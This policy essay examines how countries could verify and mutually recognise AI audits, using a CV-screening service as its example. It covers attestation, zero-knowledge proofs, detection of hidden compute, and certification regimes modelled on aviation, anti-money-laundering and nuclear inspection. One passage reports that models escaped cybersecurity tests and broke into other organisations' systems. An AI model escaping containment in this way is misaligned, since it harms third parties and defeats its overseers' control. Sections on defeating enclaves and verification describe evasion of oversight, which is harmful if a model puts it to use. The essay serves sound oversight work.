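The employers' country could combine the methods. The model company publishes the fingerprint of its 14 September version, and the vendor publishes one for its instructions. The auditor then writes 1,000 new pairs of CVs and sends them to an enclave. The enclave returns the scores, and the auditor uses them to calculate the age gap. The public log records the two fingerprints, the date and the result.

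From then on, each score an employer receives carries a signed statement with the same two fingerprints, which the employer's software checks automatically. If the model company switches to a new version, the fingerprints stop matching on the first application the new version scores. This is much better than the hourly statistical check described earlier, which can only suggest that something has changed. However, it requires the model company to cooperate.

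Zero-knowledge proofs could provide a second check that does not depend on the chip maker. The authority might pick 300 of the year's scores at random and ask for proofs. If the company had used a different model for 1 per cent of applicants, the authority would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one case. This works only if the vendor commits to its logs before it learns which cases the authority has chosen.

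An inspector would still have to visit the vendor. No proof about the model can show that the vendor deletes low-ranked CVs before a recruiter sees them, or that it runs a second, unregistered service for one large client.

### Systems that nobody has declared

To prove that a declared computer runs a declared model, a company needs evidence about only that computer. To prove that the company runs no other models, it would need evidence about every computer it could use, including rented ones abroad. Even the best mathematics does not help, because a proof about one machine contains no information about another.

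Investigators therefore have to look for traces. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods of detecting unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres into three groups. Some, such as satellite imaging, need little or no access to the suspected country. Others, such as inspections, need its permission, and the rest need rules for advanced hardware.

How well such methods work depends on the size of the hidden project. Suppose a developer secretly trains a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in several registration proposals, on chips that each perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second in practice. That takes 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds, so finishing in 100 days would require about 29,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw around 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes. A site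 that size is hard to conceal, although the developer could spread the chips over many smaller buildings.

Counting chips gives another check. If sales records show that a country has received 100,000 advanced chips, and inspectors find 97,000 in declared data centres, 3,000 are missing. Those 3,000 would need more than two and a half years to train such a model. Some may have broken, so the authority would want to see the broken chips. The method fails if the country makes its own chips and does not let anyone count them, or if smugglers bring in more.

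None of this would reveal a hidden screening service, which could run on one server with eight chips. For finding systems that small, complaints, purchase records and whistleblowers are more promising than satellites. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its Scientific Advisory Board, includes legal protection for whistleblowers among the main mechanisms, alongside software and hardware. Cross-border checks can therefore offer fairly good assurance that no one has secretly trained a giant model, but almost none that every model in use is registered.

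### What could still go wrong

The most serious doubt about attestation is that when an enclave sits in a rival country's data centre, the people running it have the time, money and physical access to attack it. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, concluded that the technology makes attacks harder but is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. It also noted a lack of security certifications. The paper is about cloud computing in general, but a government that wanted to cheat on an AI agreement would be such an administrator. Attestation therefore seems adequate today for checking a commercial vendor with a reputation to lose, but not, on its own, for checks between rival powers.

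Neither the United States nor China is likely to rely on a chip that only the other can inspect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists Nvidia, Google and China's Huawei among the designers that have built or announced secure enclaves, so each side could run the same test on its own hardware. Schnabl and colleagues point out that using several kinds of enclave makes results harder to fake but secrets easier to steal. Suppose each of two designs has an independent 5 per cent chance of a serious flaw. If the authority accepts only results on which both agree, a cheat would have to break both designs, which is possible in 0.25 per cent of cases, while a thief would need to break only one, which is possible in almost 10 per cent.

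Secrets can also leak through the audit results. A model with 744 billion parameters, stored at one byte per parameter, takes up about 744 gigabytes. If results are limited to one megabyte a day, a dishonest auditor would need about 2,000 years to smuggle out a full copy. But a description of an unusual training method might fit on a page. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* therefore proposes a standard interface that gives auditors useful signals without the raw parameters, combined with controls on all outgoing information.

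Politics may be a bigger obstacle than any of these. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported in September that the US and China had agreed to keep talking and had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Such a system would fall far short of letting inspectors in. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that the talks should remain a modest exchange of technical practices rather than aim for an arms-control-style deal.

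Some on the Chinese side are also interested in verification. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong supports repeatable third-party tests and notes that cryptography can prove that something happened without revealing a model's parameters or data. It is easier for scholars to endorse a principle than for governments to open data centres, but joint research would not require either government to open one.

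### What pilot trials could settle

Trials could resolve some of these doubts with measurements. The most useful trials let skilled attackers try to cheat. Amodo reports that the start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site for verification methods on Nvidia servers. A government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo is building a system that copies a data centre's network traffic and recomputes parts of the work to check whether the results match.

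The attackers need many attempts because, as with the 300 clean test CVs, the system must catch about 300 substitutions in a row to show that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of them. Even then, that result applies only to the tricks this team knew.

A second trial should repeat Google's double-blind test on a computer that belongs to neither side, with software that outsiders can rebuild. It would show whether closing the gaps that Trask and colleagues describe only takes more engineering time, as they suggest, or whether companies will refuse to open the remaining code. A CV-screening service would be a good subject, since its secrets are worth much less than a frontier developer's and two friendly countries could arrange the test under existing contracts. They should record how many weeks the lawyers and code reviewers need, because that may determine whether a small vendor can afford the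 process.

Designs for verification between rival states are at an earlier stage. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes equipment that could be added to existing data centres. Cankaya presents the paper as a working draft for specialists to correct. A government could separately test the search for hidden systems by having one team set up a few undeclared clusters of different sizes and counting how many a second team finds using only electricity records, chip sales and satellite images.

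## How countries could agree to accept and enforce audits

Suppose the CV-screening service passes its age-discrimination test in the vendor's country, and technical checks confirm that employers abroad use the version the auditor tested. The authority in the employers' country must still decide whether a foreign audit counts under its own law. It also needs a remedy if the vendor's government lets auditors approve systems that should fail.

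Governments have four main legal designs to choose from, and they could combine them:

| Design | Who is examined | Who does the examining | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition | the company | auditors in its home country | the company gets no certificate; a careless country loses its partners' trust |
| Jurisdictional certification | the national regulator | an international body | other countries restrict AI trade with that country |
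| Direct inspection | the company | international inspectors | the inspectors report to member governments |
| Market access rules | the company or product | the importing country, or auditors it accepts | the company cannot sell there |

### Accepting each other's audits

Mutual recognition requires the least change because each country keeps its own rules. An auditor in the vendor's country tests the service against the rules of every country where the vendor has customers. Authorities in those countries accept the report as if one of their own auditors had written it. If an audit costs $20,000, a vendor with customers in ten countries pays for one audit and a few extra tests instead of $200,000 for ten separate audits.

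Before two governments accept each other's audits, each has to trust the people who supervise the other's auditors, and that can take years. In 1998 the United States and the EU agreed to work towards relying on each other's inspections of medicine factories. The American regulator finished assessing the EU's national inspectorates only in 2019, although both sides had decades of experience with such inspections. The work also multiplies if countries make agreements in pairs, because ten countries need 45 agreements and twenty need 190.

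A vendor could also try auditors in several countries until one passes its service. If each audit has a 10 per cent chance of passing a biased service by mistake, and the mistakes are independent, a vendor that quietly tries auditors in ten countries has about a 65 per cent chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>). A single pass would open all ten markets. The partners could prevent this by making auditors record every audit, including failed and abandoned ones, under the system's shared registry number.

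The EU's AI Act already allows testing bodies in other countries to certify products for the European market if their government has an agreement with the EU. This doesn't currently help the screening service, because vendors of hiring systems assess their own products.

### Certifying governments

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries. The organization would set minimum standards for civilian AI and check whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them. National regulators would still deal with the companies. In the paper's sketch, regulators would license data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, the development and release of models above a training threshold such as 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and the companies that train those models.

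Other countries would penalize an uncertified country by banning imports of products whose supply chains include its AI, and could refuse to sell it advanced chips. Normally a government has to find the political will to punish a violator, and each government hopes another will do it. The strictest version makes imposing these bans a condition of certification, so a government that spared a violator would risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement could unravel quickly if a few key markets left.

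For the screening service, both the vendor's country and the model company's country would need certificates. This would help the employers' country, which cannot inspect either company. But an import ban is hard to apply to less visible uses of AI. A customs officer can't tell whether a furniture maker designed a chair with an uncertified model, and a business can download an open-weight model without going through customs. The ban would probably have to cover AI services and products that contain AI, but not goods that were only designed with it.

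### How aviation audits states

The closest precedent is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that audits how well governments supervise aviation. It does not directly audit airlines or airports. By January 2025 it had carried out audit activities in 187 countries, which oversee 99 per cent of international air traffic.

ICAO's auditors use a standard list of questions about a country's laws, staff, licensing, inspections and handling of known faults. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer. When a country fixes the fault behind an unsatisfactory answer, its score rises, and ICAO may send a team to confirm the repair.

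Countries scored an average of 67.71 per cent at the end of 2024 (ICAO 2025). Among the eight elements of supervision that ICAO measures, they scored lowest on resolving safety problems (57.14 per cent) and second lowest on continuing surveillance (63.07 per cent). An AI regime is likely to show the same pattern, because a parliament can copy a model law within months but an authority may need years to recruit people who can test a language model.

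ICAO also struggles to keep its results current. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026), the audit programme's newsletter, reports only 20 activities and seven postponements in 2025. At that pace, one activity in each of the 187 countries would take more than nine years. Auditors identified 2,862 faults that year and closed 985, so the backlog probably grew. The programme's deputy director wants to explore time limits for old results, but ICAO has not formally decided.

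Regulators change more slowly than AI models, so a three-year-old audit of a regulator would still have some value. But a regulator that could test chatbots well in 2023 might be unable to test AI agents in 2026. An AI body would need to recheck regulators' technical skills every year or so, even if it examined their laws and budgets less often.

### How ICAO came to publish its results

ICAO began these audits in 1999 and at first told each country only about its own failings. It then arranged for every member state to receive all the audits, along with each country's plan to fix its failings, as FlightGlobal's *Accident spate injects new urgency into body’s efforts* describes.

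At a conference in Montreal in March 2006, countries debated whether to publish ICAO's audit results. FlightGlobal reported that six African states, Panama and Cuba wanted to keep the results from the public because they feared publication would hurt their airlines and tourism. ICAO's leader, Assad Kotaite, offered all countries two years to bring their supervision up to standard before publication. Within half an hour, countries that had just spoken against the plan supported it, and many asked for money to make the improvements. The World Bank and the European Commission replied that they would help only countries that agreed to disclosure.

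At a 2006 conference, directors general of civil aviation agreed unanimously that audit results should be published, but ICAO still needed each country's consent. ICAO's *Directors General of Civil Aviation Agree on Greater Transparency* (2006) set a deadline of 23 March 2008 for consenting and promised to name the countries that missed it. About 70 countries had consented by the end of the conference, and a later FlightGlobal report put the number at 188 out of 190.

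However, countries agreed to publish different amounts of detail. By July 2008, half of the 28 countries with results online from the newer audits had posted only a chart, and another 47 had agreed to do the same, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2008). ICAO's *USOAP Results* now lets readers compare countries' scores in each technical area. The scores show which regulators are weak but do little to explain why.

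ICAO handles airport and airline security findings differently, posting serious concerns on a restricted portal because a terrorist could use the details. At the end of 2024, 24 of these concerns remained unresolved in 11 countries. An AI body could likewise publish how many inspectors a country has and how often they test, but tell only governments if the country's largest data centre is easy to break into.

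### What follows a bad result

ICAO's most serious finding, a "significant safety concern", means that a country is letting an operator such as an airline keep working without meeting minimum requirements, which creates an immediate risk. ICAO sends the technical details to every member state, and each decides how to respond. At the end of 2024, nine such concerns remained open in six countries: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. One dated from 2018, so disclosure alone does not always get a problem fixed.

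The United States adds a commercial penalty. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) typically spends a week examining a foreign regulator against ICAO's standards, as described in its *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*. The FAA puts a country that fails even one of the eight elements into Category 2. That country's airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones.

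The FAA moved Mexico to Category 2 in 2021. According to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment*, American airlines also had to stop selling seats on Mexican-operated flights under their own names. The penalty spared passengers who had already booked and hurt mainly the airlines that wanted to grow, so those airlines had a reason to press their own government to fix the problems.

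A similar rule for AI would let the 312 employers keep using the screening service but stop the vendor from signing up new employers. This would be a reasonable response to a weak regulator. It would be too mild if an audit had shown that the service itself discriminated, so authorities would also need the power to suspend a single product.

The American programme seems to have worked. Two-thirds of the regulators in the first assessments had deficiencies, but by 2022 about 90 per cent of rated countries met the standards, according to FAA (2022). Part of the improvement may be due to the FAA's practice of removing countries from its list when their airlines have stopped serving the United States and their regulators no longer deal with the agency. If 80 of 100 rated countries pass and ten failing countries are removed, the pass rate rises from 80 to 89 per cent even though no regulator has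 improved.

Trager and colleagues also point out that aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in passengers. Better engines, radar and navigation must explain much of this decline. The figures show that an industry can grow quickly under international supervision, but not that supervision made flying safe.

A country can refuse to let a foreign aircraft land, but its residents can use a rented AI model hosted abroad over the internet. Governments and airlines also agree on what a crash is. There is no comparable agreement on how much help an AI model may give with a cyberattack, or how large a difference in its treatment of age groups counts as discrimination.

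### Mutual evaluations against money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) shows that governments can accept and enforce reviews of their laws without a treaty. Experts from member countries evaluate other members' laws against 40 recommendations. They also judge whether the laws achieve 11 results, such as catching and punishing money launderers. The FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey" or "black" list.

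Grading laws and results separately would suit AI well, because a country could otherwise earn a certificate by passing a strong law that it has too few inspectors to enforce. Trager and colleagues report that 76 per cent of countries complied with the recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. They add that trends in money laundering are hard to measure, so nobody can be sure how much crime the rules prevented. An AI body would also struggle to measure whether it had prevented rare catastrophes, but it could measure some ordinary harms, for example by sending test CVs to hiring services in a sample of certified countries.

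The FATF's lists put pressure on countries because most international payments pass through banks, which check customers from listed countries more closely. AI has no equivalent gatekeeper. Cloud companies and app stores could do some of this checking, but not for downloaded models.

### Sending inspectors to companies

An international body could also inspect AI companies itself, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. The agency's inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons have declared their nuclear material correctly and are not diverting it to bombs. If they find a serious violation, the agency can refer the country to the UN Security Council.

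For AI, this would give the employers' country a finding that did not depend on the vendor's government, and make it harder for a government to protect its favourite company. But the nuclear analogy is flawed in several ways.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main inspection duties fall on countries without nuclear weapons. The AI equivalent would be to inspect every country except the United States and China, where the most capable models come from. Both countries also have vetoes in the Security Council, so either could block action if one of its developers were referred there. Trager and colleagues consider Security Council referrals too political and too slow for AI.

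Models are also much harder to count than plutonium, because anyone with access to a model's parameters can copy them in minutes. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that material can't be copied. Advanced chips are more like plutonium in this respect, so an international inspectorate would do better to count chips than models.

The IAEA's history also supports the fear that inspections leak secrets. Trager and colleagues note that some countries are believed to have learned nuclear technology through the agency. Their design avoids most of this risk because foreign officials would examine the American regulator, for example, but never enter an American laboratory. Other countries would therefore have to trust the regulator's account of what happens inside the laboratories.

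The discovery of secret nuclear sites in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War led the IAEA to start considering intelligence from member governments. It limited how many staff saw this material, made them sign confidentiality agreements and kept its own ability to check the claims. An AI audit body could handle warnings about hidden data centres the same way, though a government could plant false warnings to get inspectors into a rival's laboratory.

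### Making market access depend on an audit

A country can also act alone and refuse any AI product that lacks an acceptable audit. This is the fastest design for a large market because it needs no agreement with the exporter's government. It may achieve little for a small market, since a developer can stop selling there.

Trade law limits such rules but does not forbid them. Trager and colleagues argue that World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements allow restrictions that protect health, safety or essential security, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily or disguise protectionism. WTO judges may weigh how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how severely the measure restricts trade, and whether a milder one is reasonably available.

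Jurisdictional certification could be awkward when a vendor in a country with no AI regulator has passed a demanding audit by a respected foreign firm. Banning the vendor's service because of its government's failings seems harsher than necessary when the importing country could accept the audit instead. An exception for companies with a strong audit would make the rule fairer and easier to defend. The EU does something similar in aviation, where it has banned all airlines from certain countries except named ones that meet the standards.

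The exception would put less pressure on governments to improve, because their best companies would no longer need them to. That seems acceptable for services such as CV screening. But for models that could cause a catastrophe, auditing the company is a poor substitute for a home regulator that can order it to stop training.

### The European Commission's first test

The EU has gone furthest in applying its own rules to foreign developers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as the language model inside the screening service. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with yearly sales of $50 billion could be fined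 up to $1.5 billion, compared with a maximum first penalty of $1 million under Illinois's audit law.

The first companies to face these powers may be OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models escaped from cybersecurity tests and broke into other organisations' systems. The Commission's AI Office asked the companies for more information in October, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported. Formal investigations could begin as early as December, according to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026). On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

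Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market or into service. A developer can argue that this exemption covers a cybersecurity test inside its own laboratory.

The Commission could reply that developers of the most powerful models must reduce serious risks from a model's development as well as from its sale, and must keep the model secure. It could also argue that the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", since the models reached real companies' computers. This argument is weaker because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, which hardly describes an accidental escape. The exemption also ends once a model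 is on the market, so the outcome may depend on whether each incident involved a released model or an experimental one.

If the developers' reading of the law prevails, Europe could punish developers for unsafe products but not for unsafe experiments, even when an experiment harmed a European company. An international agreement should therefore explicitly cover large training runs and dangerous tests, whether or not the developer sells the resulting model.

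The case also shows why some conflicts between countries are harder to resolve than the one over age discrimination. The screening service can meet different limits on the age gap in different countries, but a laboratory in California has only one set of barriers between its test computers and the internet. If American officials accept those barriers and the Commission doesn't, the company must either rebuild them to the European standard or risk losing the European market.

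One solution is for the developer's home authority to lead the investigation and share its file with the other authorities, which would have the right to act if it had not reached a decision within, for instance, 60 days. The EU's privacy law has a lead-authority system for member states. Critics have long complained that Ireland's regulator, which leads investigations of several large American technology companies, moves too slowly, so the deadline would be the most important part of the agreement.

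### The United States, China and the UN

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI developers, have agreed to talk, which is far less than accepting each other's audits. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their two statements, which promised another exchange in or by November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the countries will also speed up work on military crisis communications. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

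On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised expectations for the next meeting, in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the dialogue would include exchanging methods for testing models. This would be a small first step towards the two countries recognising each other's audits, since neither could rely on a test it did not understand.

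After the leaders met on 19 November, Bessent instead announced that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If the promised November session on AI took place, neither government appears to have publicised it. At an event on 23 November, the think tank Brookings was still asking *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026).

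The channel could still be useful. If an American model broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a quick explanation might persuade Beijing that the break-in was an accident. But the channel would carry only what each government chose to report.

The wider relationship between the United States and China also makes certification harder. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Trager and colleagues would reward good regulation with access to chips. China has little reason to seek that reward if the United States intends to withhold its best chips for strategic reasons anyway.

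In September, OpenAI suggested the more modest route of working through the national AI safety institutes. This would build on the institutes' joint tests and could develop into mutual recognition among countries that already trust one another. But most of the institutes cannot compel a developer to cooperate, and China does not belong to their network.

The UN has the widest membership but the weakest powers. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel summarises evidence without telling governments what to do, and neither body can inspect a company or certify a regulator. Trager and colleagues think scientific panels usefully complement certification, because standards need an agreed account of the risks. The dialogue gives countries outside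 the main AI talks a place to object to standards before countries with larger markets impose them.

### Sovereignty, competition and capture

A government may object that foreigners should not judge its laws. Jurisdictional certification partly answers this objection, since each country can choose how to meet the minimum standards and its own officials deal with its companies. But a country's consent would not be very free if refusing meant losing access to the American or European market. Governments can also resist by delaying audits. They asked to postpone about 30 per cent of ICAO's security audits between 2022 and 2024. An AI body could reduce delays by publishing each postponement and letting a certificate expire on its original date.

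Countries with leading developers worry more about competition. If the United States required six weeks of audits before each release and China did not, American companies would lose time and perhaps customers. Import rules help because a Chinese developer would need an equivalent audit to sell in the same markets, but they do not help where rivals compete mainly at home or for military advantage. A group of importing countries could start without the United States or China, as long as its market was large enough that developers would rather be audited than leave it. The EU might manage this alone, but it would have to accept getting some models late.

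Capture is a danger at every level. Large developers could write standards that only they can afford to meet, and powerful governments could use certificates to reward allies. Two of the twelve co-authors of the certification proposal worked at Microsoft. This does not refute the proposal, but a certification body with similar ties would need rules to prevent companies from dominating it. Trager and colleagues describe one model, the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and gives equal votes to its environmental, social and economic members.

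The IAEA reserves board seats for the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and an international AI body might need a similar rule to get the United States and China to join. It would be safer to give those countries a say over the audit standards but not over individual verdicts, which professional staff could reach and publish before any government could block them.

The staff would also need secure funding. ICAO's audit programmes now depend more on voluntary contributions and on experts lent by governments. A government that pays for the auditors can weaken them by withdrawing its money. Compulsory fees, for example in proportion to each country's data-centre capacity, would reduce that leverage.

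### The cost to poorer countries

Certification could be hardest on countries with few AI specialists. If 30 small countries each hired 15 specialists at $80,000 a year, they would spend $36 million in total. If they shared a team of 60 instead, and each employed two officials of its own, the 120 salaries would total $9.6 million, or $320,000 per country. These figures are illustrative, but sharing would save a lot of money under most assumptions.

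Trager and colleagues propose that an international body examine companies at the request of governments that lack the staff, while those governments keep the power to punish the companies. If the same body then certifies one of those governments, it has a conflict of interest because it would be judging its own work. Separate teams would help, and an outside reviewer could recheck a random sample.

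After an ICAO aviation audit of the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained local staff, and the country resolved a significant safety concern. Similar help after AI audits is feasible for one country at a time, but it would be much harder to provide to a hundred countries at once because so few people can examine advanced AI.

Most poorer countries would use AI far more often than they developed it, so they need protection as buyers more urgently than a certificate as producers. They could receive the full audits of products sold there without first building their own regulator. The certificate would matter more to a software firm in Nairobi or Dhaka that wanted to sell a screening service abroad. Such firms would need the help and a grace period like ICAO's two years before the import bans began.
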